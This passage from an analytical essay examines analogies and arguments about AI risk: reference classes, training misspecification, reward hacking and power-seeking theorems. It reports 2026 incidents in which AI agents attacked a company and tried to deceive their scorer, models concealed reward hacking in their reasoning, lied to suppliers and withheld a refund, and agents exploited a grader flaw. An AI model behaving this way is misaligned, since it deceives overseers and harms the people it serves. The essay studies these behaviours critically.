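Leong thinks Cotra and Wiblin had done this reasonably well. After the chimpanzee analogy, Wiblin brought up the view that AI is a tool, like a toaster or, more sympathetically, Google Maps, and that such tools have never gone out of control. Cotra answered that people wrote Google Maps by deciding what it should do and writing code that does it, and that nobody makes modern AI systems this way. Her answer is good because it identifies the feature that makes Google Maps predictable and explains why AI lacks it. But Barnett objected that informed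 optimists such as Robin Hanson don't think of AI as Google Maps, so Cotra and Wiblin had chosen a rival analogy that was easy to rebut. Pairing analogies protects against selective choice only if the other side would accept the analogy chosen for it, and Hanson would presumably have preferred to compare AI to a child.

### A search for all the cases

Eight months before Barnett's essay, Zach Freitas-Groff attempted the kind of search Barnett asks for. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), he collected several reference classes to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong. For each, he estimated how often the newcomer caused an extinction, or what share of the available resources it ended up controlling. The table gives some of his estimates of the risk of extinction over fifty years.

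| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a far more intelligent one | 0 | 67% | 6.69% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.104% | 0.072% |

The highest figures are based on what happened to large animals after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff notes that the more weight people give to the effect of humans on other species, the more they should worry about AI. This is a quantitative version of the second species argument.

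The estimated risk from a new invention depends heavily on how past inventions are counted. No invention has made humanity extinct, but that doesn't mean the chance is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which after *n* inventions without extinction gives the next one a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1) of causing it. That is about 6 per cent after seven inventions and about 0.6 per cent after eighty. So someone who treats all explosives as one invention gets a higher estimate than someone who counts gunpowder, dynamite and TNT separately.

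The method of averaging also affects the results. The table uses the arithmetic mean, but Freitas-Groff also gives a geometric mean, which very small figures lower much more. For species that met a more intelligent one, using the geometric mean reduces the average risk of extinction from 6.69 to 0.52 per cent, and the average share of resources that the more intelligent species took from about 6 to 0.014 per cent.

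Across all the classes, the estimated probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The estimated share of humanity's present resources that AI would control ranges from 5 to 60 per cent. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and full of judgement calls, and offers the figures as a starting point for people to adjust. He concludes that reference classes justify concern about AI, but most of them don't support a probability of doom above one half.

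Critics of this method call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to get a high or a low number. I expect Barnett would welcome this, but the highest number is more than 1,600 times the lowest, which leaves plenty of room for the selective choice he complains about.

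### A catalogue of precedents

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) is the strongest defence of historical cases so far. The essay appeared in the journal *SuperIntelligence* and, in January 2026, on the forum LessWrong. It describes thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with cases where something similar has already done serious harm. Its author, who wrote it with extensive help from ChatGPT and Gemini, wants to show that fears about superintelligence extend familiar patterns rather than being fantasies.

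The breadth of the catalogue is a strength, because it goes beyond parties with human ambitions. The essay includes cancer cells, which divert the body's blood supply to themselves and evade its immune system without wanting anything. It also describes how, in 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes, without any greed on the software's part, while the staff could not work out what to switch off.

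The selection is clearest in the chapter on mercenaries. In all ten of its cases, including Vortigern's Saxons, the Mamluks and the Catalan Company, the hired party turned on its employer or outgrew it. The Praetorian Guard auctioned off the Roman throne, and the Wagner Group sent armed columns towards Moscow in 2023. The chapter omits the loyal Varangian Guard. It even includes the Polish soldiers whom Napoleon sent to put down a slave rebellion in Haiti, although only some of them changed sides, and they did so because they thought the rebels were right.

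The events in Rome on 6 May 1527 could serve as an example of either treacherous or loyal mercenaries. An army of the emperor Charles V, much of it hired and most of it unpaid, broke into the city and sacked it against his wishes. The pope had hired soldiers too, and 147 of his 189 Swiss guards died while the rest got him to safety. A list of treacherous mercenaries would include the emperor's men and leave out the Swiss guards.

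One reader of the essay raised the same objection to its other chapters. Bodies fight off most cancers and parasites, most companies serve their shareholders fairly well, and most governments are not controlled by their own guards. The reader argued that a list of failures is not a compelling argument for risk unless the author also explains why the defences that usually work would fail against a superintelligence. The author agreed that the essay would have been stronger if it had included examples of successful defences.

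A list of failures is still useful. Air accident investigators study the flights that crashed, not the millions that landed, to learn what goes wrong and how to prevent it. The essay's example of Air France 447, whose crew lost control after ice blocked the speed sensors, is valuable in this way. But nobody could work out the risk of flying from accident reports alone. The essay supports the claim that each of the thirteen failures can happen, and it gives developers something to check for. It doesn't support its conclusion that people are taking on roles that history has shown to be "fatally exposed", because that is a claim about how such roles usually turn out.

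A long list of examples also makes it easy to include a false one. The essay repeats the well-known story that Soviet factories with a quota measured in tons made a few enormous, useless nails. Readers traced it to a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. One of them offered a real replacement from the region of Ryazan, where the local party leader met an impossible promise of meat by slaughtering almost all the cattle, which left few to slaughter the next year. The point about badly chosen targets holds without the nail story, which suggests that it never depended much on the story.

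### What analogies do to audiences

Barnett's complaint is partly about how analogies affect listeners' thinking, and there is some evidence on this. AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, on the arguments it had collected. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a second estimate. In the main round, 20 per cent of participants raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 per cent.

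One of the eleven arguments, included as a control, was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, perhaps because they judged it as an argument about music, but it was also the third worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. So when an audience calls an analogy compelling, that may be weak evidence that the analogy has changed anyone's mind.

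The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using catastrophic tools. The second species argument was in the next group, along with other arguments about dangerous new agents. But only about 45 people read each argument, so the order could easily be due to chance. In a small earlier round, AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. If that result holds up in larger samples, following Leong's advice to present rival analogies together would considerably change what audiences conclude.

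A longer event can change people's views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after an evening at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

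This fits a remark by one of Barnett's commenters, that an analogy is a quick template for something you haven't thought about at all. But the people at Harvard had chosen to come, and they heard a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session, so nobody can tell whether an analogy changed their views. Researchers could test this by adapting the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which people read briefing packets about AI systems in either human-like or neutral language and gave their views before and after. One group would read an argument with the gorilla analogy, and another would read the same argument without it.

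Most people have their own analogies for AI before they hear anyone else's. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like". They sorted about 90 per cent of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 main metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. They also used language models to score how human, warm and competent each answer made AI seem. Over the period, the score for human-likeness rose by 34 per cent and that for warmth by 41 per cent. On the whole, people saw AI as warm and capable, a very different picture from the one in Russell's gorilla analogy.

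The metaphors and scores together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI, and slightly less of the variation in their willingness to use it. People who called AI a thief trusted it less. But the study can't show that the metaphor caused the distrust, since someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief.

Experiments can separate the two, and Cheng and colleagues cite some about crime. People who read about crime as a virus infecting a city were more inclined to favour rehabilitation, while those who read about it as a beast preying on the city were more inclined to favour punishment. But Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated this work in 2014 with further controls and found no effect of the metaphor. It would be rash to assume that a single comparison with a beast, or with an alien, has much effect on what people think.

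Experts also divide according to what they think AI resembles. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a controllable tool, like other software, that people can turn off if it misbehaves. In the other, future AI is more like a species than a tool and will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Thirty-seven per cent of all the experts agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. This supports Leong, who told Barnett that many people think of AI as a tool, even if the best-known optimists don't.

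The experts who were least worried also knew least about the concepts used in AI safety. According to the survey's detailed results, 63 per cent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (The summary says that just 21 per cent had heard of it, which contradicts that figure.) People who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come first, and the survey doesn't establish that experts accept the tool analogy because they don't know these concepts. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied. He also gave the experts a short text to read, such as a passage by Stuart Russell or a news article that did not mention extinction, and none of the texts had a clear effect on their views.

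### "Algorithmic immigrants"

Barnett worries that analogies give people false beliefs about AI. They can also spread hostile beliefs about whatever AI is compared with. This matters more when AI is compared with immigrants than with chimpanzees, because the hostility is then directed at people.

On 9 September 2026, Joe Allen, formerly the "transhumanism editor" of Steve Bannon's podcast, debated the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale before a right-wing audience in Dallas. According to Smith's report, *AI loses a Dallas debate* (2026), Allen called the data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" and said that they had already broken out and invaded other companies. He was referring to the attack on Hugging Face, carried out by software that an American company had built and was running. Lonsdale answered with his own analogies, placing AI in the American tradition of Kitty Hawk,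 the railroads and the 747. Judging by the applause, the audience preferred Allen.

Harari and Grace had both kept some distance from the claim that immigrants are a threat, but Allen affirmed it. Novak quotes him explaining that someone might not want a mosque in the neighbourhood because "the people in there aren't like me" and don't want the same future. He then went straight on to the data centre. He also called AI "the greater replacement", after the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants.

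His argument depends on the audience already feeling hostile towards Muslims, so that they can extend the hostility to data centres. Like the appeals to consistency that Tristan Harris and Grace make, it gives everyone else no reason to fear AI, but he also tells those who do feel the hostility that it is justified, which can hurt a family on its way to a mosque. People also learn very little about AI from the comparison, because AI systems run on a company's servers and the company trains their behaviour, and neither is true of Muslims who move to Texas.

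Allen made a better argument in the same debate. He said that if human employees of a corporation were whispering to a child to kill himself, they would face charges. This comparison also likens AI to people, but the act and the harm are the same in both cases, which raises the question of why the company behind the AI should be treated more leniently. Lonsdale could have replied that a company can't foresee everything its software will say, which would have moved the debate to AI itself.

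## Where a stronger party's goals come from

Saxon warriors and Mamluk recruits arrived with human desires, whereas an AI system's goals come from the process its developers used to make it. Many people who fear an AI takeover think things will go wrong in this process, which has no counterpart in stories about mercenaries and immigrants.

The omission can lead listeners to overestimate or underestimate the danger. They may assume that an AI would have human greed, but they may also assume that it would have the traits that keep greed in check. People get tired, care what others think and usually stop at some point, but an AI might do none of these things.

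### From a measure to a goal

The argument about training goes roughly like this:

1. Developers want a system to do something that they can't fully state, such as helping people.
2. They therefore choose a measure that stands in for it, such as whether a person approves of the system's answer.
3. Training adjusts the system many times over, so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely.
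4. Several different goals would lead to high scores in training, and the score alone can't distinguish between them.
5. In use, the system meets situations where those goals call for different behaviour, and it may do something the developers never wanted.

Suppose the farmers who took in the lawyer buy an AI clerk instead. Its developers train it on 1,000 tax returns, and it earns a point whenever an accountant approves its work. The accountant judges 980 returns correctly and 20 wrongly. A clerk that aims for the correct tax and always finds it scores 980, while an equally skilled clerk that aims for the accountant's approval scores 1,000. If training favours either clerk, it favours the one that aims for approval.

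The difference between the two clerks appears when a return is too complicated for the accountant to check. One clerk still works out the correct tax, while the other writes whatever will look right. Most farmers would never notice, and nobody in the village can tell the clerks apart until the tax office writes back.

The developers misspecified the goal by rewarding approval when they wanted correct returns. The clerk's behaviour is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. People do this too. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, compare it to a student who learns to write essays that say what an opinionated professor wants to hear. The student only has to notice how the professor gives marks, and needn't be wicked or especially clever.

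A perfect measure would not completely solve the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a simple video game. They rewarded it for reaching the coin, which was exactly what they wanted, but in training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It did better if they had moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels. That is encouraging, but developers can use this fix only if they think of what to vary in training.

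The argument explains how an AI could end up with a goal nobody intended, but not how often this happens or how bad the goal would be. An AI clerk that wants an accountant's approval would be a nuisance, but it would endanger humanity only if it also had a reason to seize resources or power and was able to do so.

### Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice

In some old stories, unlike in the case of mercenaries, people give the stronger party its goal. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used one of them, the sorcerer's apprentice, in a 1960 article in *Science*. In Goethe's version, the apprentice enchants a broom to carry water while his master is out, then can't remember the word that stops it. He splits it with an axe, and both halves carry water. Wiener worried partly that a machine might act so much faster than its operators that they would realise too late that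 they should have switched it off. He wrote that people had therefore better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

Stuart Russell uses the story of King Midas, who asks for everything he touches to turn to gold and then can't eat, to illustrate a badly specified goal. Midas's wish left out everything he took for granted. Russell has also described the general problem mathematically. If an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, a system that maximises it will often push the others to extreme values, because even a tiny gain in the objective outweighs any change in something the objective ignores. If people care about one of the things it ignores, they may lose it.

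Neither story needs a treacherous servant, and the broom would have been perfectly safe with a better instruction.

But both stories end with someone more powerful undoing the mistake. The sorcerer comes home and stops the brooms, and the god Bacchus tells Midas to wash off his gift in a river. The stories are too comforting in this respect, because nobody could do the same for people who had given a superintelligence the wrong goal. The broom and the god also take words more literally than AI systems now usually do, which makes the stories too alarming in another way. If someone told a chatbot in 2026 that they wanted everything they touched to turn to gold, it would probably ask whether they meant to include their food.

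### Ants who set the goals

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers a weaker party whose concepts are too limited for any wish to come out well, unlike Midas, who could have made a better wish if he had been wiser. Unlike Stephen Hawking's ants, who had no say in what the engineers did, Conitzer's ants have somehow shaped the goals of humans. Seven short memoirs by these humans describe the results. The humans count as aligned if they do what the ants would want according to the ants' own concepts, and Conitzer assumes that the ants can bring this about.

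In one memoir, humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they have covered much of the land with anteater farms. They release each animal right beside an ant colony and spear it at once, because killing it feels best then. Sometimes the anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans. This is reward hacking, but it differs from the stories about Midas because he could have foreseen the problem with his food, while the ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

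The other memoirs describe attempts to avoid such surprises:

| What the ants allow humans to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges | Humans never study disease, and many colonies die |
| Study anything, but act only as before | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and go on building bridges |
| Give information, but not intervene | They can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection |
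| Act on their own theories, in ways that ants can recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not develop an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, who stay on Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood it | A council argues about whether ants would like to travel near the speed of light |

Conitzer is unusually clear that his analogy is meant to ask what success would look like if it were possible. He grants that real ants could never have done this, and that humans and ants both evolved whereas people make AI. These differences don't matter to his question, which requires only that the stronger party has options the weaker one can't conceive of.

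That similarity is open to dispute. Humans worked out what a fungus is without help from anyone cleverer, which no ant will ever do. Conitzer considers the possibility that people could understand anything important if a superintelligence explained it patiently enough. He doubts it, partly because people still have so little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. However, people can judge many things by their results. Engineers build reliable lasers without an intuitive grasp of the physics, and patients take medicines whose chemistry they could not explain. Ants that could count might do the same and ask for as many living ants as possible, but humans might meet that request by keeping them in an ant farm.

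Conitzer suspects that many researchers trying to align superintelligence have something more modest in mind, such as an AI that far outdoes people in speed or engineering but not in everything. He thinks their work is valuable for such systems. If he is right, success in aligning those systems would be weak evidence about whether we could align an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants.

### Behaviour that nobody could write down

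Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to arguments that rely on how hard it is to state what people want. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), he pointed out that developers often train systems to do things that nobody can specify precisely. No one can write down exactly what makes a pattern of pixels a face, but AI systems have learned to recognise faces, and also to fly helicopters. He asked why human preferences should be so much harder.

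Later language models largely support his view. They can decline an invitation tactfully or guess what a badly worded question means, though no programmer wrote rules for either. This is a serious objection to the view that a superintelligence would misread a request as the broom did.

Garfinkel's examples are less of a problem for the argument about training. They show that training can produce a system that understands what people want, but the dispute is over whether the system will act on that understanding. A system needs to understand people whether it aims to please them or to fool them, and the clerk that aims for approval understands tax law and knows what the farmers want. The examples also don't help with Conitzer's ants. Training by example spares people from having to state what they want, but somebody still has to recognise a good result.

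Another finding on Garfinkel's side comes from an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then have it imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally reward it for success at tasks (reinforcement learning). The team found that most of the safety-related properties of its Gemini models seem to come from the first two stages, not from reinforcement learning. If so, the five steps above describe only part of how such a model gets its character, and the rest comes from imitating human writing, much as Robin Hanson would expect. The team had not expected this result, and it warned that other companies' models and later versions of Gemini might differ.

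### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. It is an answer to people who say a superintelligence would be too wise to pursue a stupid goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill is as useful for making paperclips as for curing malaria. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal.

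Some philosophers think that moral truths exist and that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them. It would still have to care about them. Conitzer adds that people might not like what it discovers. For example, the right thing for a superintelligence to do might be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

The thesis is plausible, but it is only about what is possible, not how likely a real AI is to have a bad goal. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass on lawns and in parks. Such a man could exist, but he is too unlikely to be worth planning for.

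Garfinkel disputes the argument that, because most possible goals would be terrible for humans, an AI will probably have one of those. He thinks counting possibilities is a poor way to predict technology. If an aeroplane has 100 windows that can each be open or shut, at least one window is open in all but one of the 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, but this doesn't mean that aeroplanes will fly with open windows. Similarly, most possible preferences about the atoms in a room would require tearing up the furniture, yet hardly anybody has such preferences. He argues that a forecast should consider the process that produces the technology and whether that process tends towards harmless results.

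Garfinkel is right about this, and it shifts the disagreement to how much developers can see of a model's goals. An engineer can see that a window is open, but nobody can yet reliably look inside a large AI model and find its goals, so developers have to infer them mostly from behaviour. In the tax return example, the two clerks would have behaved alike in 980 of 1,000 cases.

### What natural selection did to humans

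Human evolution is the best-known example of a process that rewarded one thing and produced a desire for another. People want sex, sweet food, friends and perhaps two or three children, all of which used to go along with passing on their genes. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children, and few men are eager to donate sperm, although doing so could give them many descendants. In the argument about training, genetic fitness corresponds to the measure, human desires to what the system learned, and the modern world to the new situation, where satisfying those desires no longer reliably passes on genes.

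Quintin Pope, the AI researcher who compares training to raising children, thinks this misdescribes what happened. Developers typically train a system in one environment and then use the finished system in another. Humans, however, learn throughout life, and a child who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it. Pope therefore regards ancient humans on the savannah and modern humans in cities as two separate training runs. In his view, people who grow up with different things naturally come to want different things, and this is not evidence that a single trained system will change its behaviour when its surroundings change.

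Pope's objection greatly weakens the comparison as a forecast. Natural selection also worked only through the genes that build a brain and its reward system, and never corrected a particular person's wishes. Developers can respond directly to an AI's behaviour, thousands of times, and can change the training if they dislike what they see.

The comparison with human evolution still shows that a long process of selection can produce minds that don't care about what it selected for. Natural selection gave people a reward system that responds to sugar, which is easy to detect, and not to the number of their great-grandchildren, which is hard to detect. Developers also reward what they can detect. But human evolution is a single case, and the result has not been a disaster for genetic fitness so far, since there are more than eight billion people.

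### What AI systems pursued in 2026

By 2026 researchers no longer had to rely on evolution for evidence, because they could examine what AI systems did when they could score highly by doing something their developers did not intend. In July that year, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that they had broken in to steal solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then sent investigators, who worked with OpenAI's records for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

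Flaws in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents were confident of this, so they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They also thought the scorer would check whether they had succeeded by the intended route, and they put a great deal of effort into finding ways to deceive it. OpenAI had not included any such check.

The case of Vortigern's Saxons would not have led anyone to expect this motive. In Bede's account, the Saxons were tempted by a rich country, whereas these agents attacked a company mostly to find out about their own exam. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on their shared message board for some hours quickly joined in. Garfinkel was right that AI systems would come to understand what people want, but these agents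 attacked despite that understanding.

But wanting a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and Wijk and colleagues mention a general inclination to help "peers". When agents reasoned about hiding what they had done, they were nearly always thinking about the automated scorer, not about people. The investigation did not cover how training produced these motives.

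The investigators learned about the agents' motives largely from what the agents wrote while reasoning, which is good evidence only if the writing reflects what drives the behaviour. An experiment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) suggests that training could make this evidence less reliable. In a small training run, not part of any product, the model's written reasoning affected its reward. According to the passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent over the run, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

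As with the clerk, the measure did not match the aim. Google wanted less cheating, but the penalty also fell on talking about cheating, and it was the talk that declined. This was one small run, and it doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere. Still, a model's silence about shortcuts shouldn't be taken as evidence that it isn't using any. Google says it avoids training its models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning.

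Gemini 4 Argon shows how hard it is to infer a goal even from good behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes a passage in which the model reasons that if it carried out a certain act of sabotage, it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper, and that it must not do that. The decision was right, but the stated reason would apply only where the sabotage might be described in a paper.

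The model behaved worse in a test by the startup Andon Labs, where it ran a simulated vending-machine business and was scored on its final bank balance. According to *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), a Russian news report, it invented confirmation emails and lied to suppliers. It also decided to ignore a customer's request for a refund on a faulty item because paying would lower its score. A dishonest shopkeeper might have done the same for the money. The test had the same weakness as Midas's wish because it measured only profit, but an honest shopkeeper would have given the refund without a rule requiring it.

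Copies of the same model can also behave quite differently. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company told the agents not to cheat and warned that it would detect any attempt. After about an hour, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and the news spread through a shared library. Nine agents exploited the flaw deliberately, and five more did so after some resistance. Sixty-two never noticed it. The other 24 refused to use it, and some reported the cheats.

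Almost two thirds of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw refused to exploit it. This result fits poorly with analogies that give the stronger party a single character, whether a mercenary's or a mother's. It also doesn't show why the agents refused. They may have cared about honest mathematics or about following instructions, or they may have believed the warning.

Developers have had some success in reducing reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1 per cent, while models from several other companies had rates in double figures. The differences suggest that reward hacking depends a good deal on what developers do, and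 is not simply a consequence of intelligence. Gray Swan says the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity were independent, a model with a rate of 0.8 per cent would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after shelving its predecessor. In September, Reuters reported that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The episode supports both sides. A leading developer had trained a model that behaved in ways it did not want, as the argument about training predicts, but it caught the problem through the kind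 of inspection Matthew Barnett relies on and didn't release the model. However, a company that keeps training a model until it passes its tests is also selecting for passing tests, so a low rate of cheating is better evidence if the developers had never seen the scenarios.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training AI on human feedback, drew a much darker conclusion in November. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, according to *Forbes Australia*, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His argument relies only on the five steps about training, not on the analogies to mercenaries or gorillas. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that models learn to game their grading. They are much weaker evidence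 for his forecast, which also depends on whether gaming the grading would lead a system to seek control and whether it could get it.

Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if AI systems had deep problems of this kind, people would probably see small failures before catastrophic ones and have time to respond. That has happened so far. Ajeya Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators and once compared training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, is less confident that it will continue. Writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence, she called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one people get.

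## Whether a stronger party needs what the weaker one has

An AI that games its grading threatens humanity only if it also has a reason to take things that people need. Comparisons with colonial conquest seem to supply one, since Europeans with guns took land from people without them. A common objection is that the conquerors came because land and wealth were scarce at home, whereas an AI has no such need, since it doesn't eat or raise children and does nothing until somebody gives it a task.

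The objection works against the analogy. If hunger for land helped cause the conquests and AI lacks that hunger, the difference is a critical disanalogy by Bartha's standard, however much more capable AI is. But most people who expect AI to seek resources rely on instrumental convergence, which requires only a goal that more resources would help achieve, and a task from a customer can be such a goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to pass a test, not acting on a hunger for the company's servers.

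### Means to almost any end

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom took up the idea in 2012 but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people file a tax return, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. They file because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of other things they want.

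Bostrom's argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent has a final goal, something it wants for its own sake, that lies at least partly in the future.
2. Some things, such as continued existence and resources, would raise its chance of achieving almost any such goal.
3. The more intelligent the agent is, the more likely it is to recognise this.
4. So a very intelligent agent will probably pursue those things, even if it places no value on them for their own sake.

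Suppose an AI's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would calculate none after somebody switched it off, and fewer if somebody changed its goal. It would calculate more if it could think better, or had better technology or more resources. These are the five things on Bostrom's list. Survival is a slightly odd notion for software, because an AI could lose one copy while another with the same goal carried on. Bostrom therefore considers keeping the goal more fundamental than keeping any particular machine running.

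A superintelligence alone in the world could still use spare resources to think faster, make backups and build defences. Even an AI that cared only about one small region of space could use the rest of the universe to protect that region. Bostrom grants that people gather far more than they need largely to gain status, friends and mates, and that a superintelligence would lack these motives if there were no one else to gain them from.

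This part of the argument applies to a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and has the technology to expand with very little effort. Bostrom says that agents without that technology may often find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort, and that nobody fully understands how equally powerful rivals would affect that decision.

### Counting goals

Bostrom's phrase "a wide range" of goals is vague, but a small example makes the claim more exact. An AI must choose between an option that leads to shutdown and one that lets it pick later between a world with more bridges, one with more music and one with more paperclips. There are 24 ways to rank the four possible outcomes, and shutdown comes first in six of them. If the AI is equally likely to have any of these rankings, the second option is best with probability 3/4. The example doesn't assume that the AI wishes to live,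 and the second option is usually best because it leads to more outcomes.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The proof takes any set of rewards and rearranges it among the states, so it doesn't need to assume that all goals are equally likely. In the example, if a ranking puts shutdown first, swapping shutdown with bridges produces a ranking that favours staying on. Swapping it with music or paperclips does the same, so every ranking in favour of shutdown has three counterparts against it.

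The theorem applies when the futures one action makes possible include a relabelled copy of all the futures another action makes possible. If the two sets of futures are separate, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as the second. An agent that has shut down usually stays in one state for ever, so for most rewards the best policy avoids shutdown.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

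POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*s* is the agent's present state, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. *V*\* is the highest total reward it could get from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards.

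All of this depends on how likely each goal is. Suppose that training makes it 90 per cent likely that the AI in the example ranks stopping first, and spreads the other 10 per cent evenly over all 24 rankings. The probability that the second option is best is then 0.1 × 3/4, or 7.5 per cent. Turner and colleagues note that if all the probability is on the goal of being in the shutdown state, that state has the most power by their definition.

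So the theorem describes the space of possible goals, but a forecast also requires knowing which goals training tends to produce. Ben Garfinkel's example of aeroplane windows illustrates this gap. Turner and colleagues also prove their results for optimal agents, whereas trained systems are only approximately optimal, and they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. But the smaller figure, 7.5 per cent, isn't reassuring either, since few people would board an aeroplane with that chance of failing to land.

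### Some power or all of it

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
2. Agents with those goals will pursue power.
3. They will pursue so much of it that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

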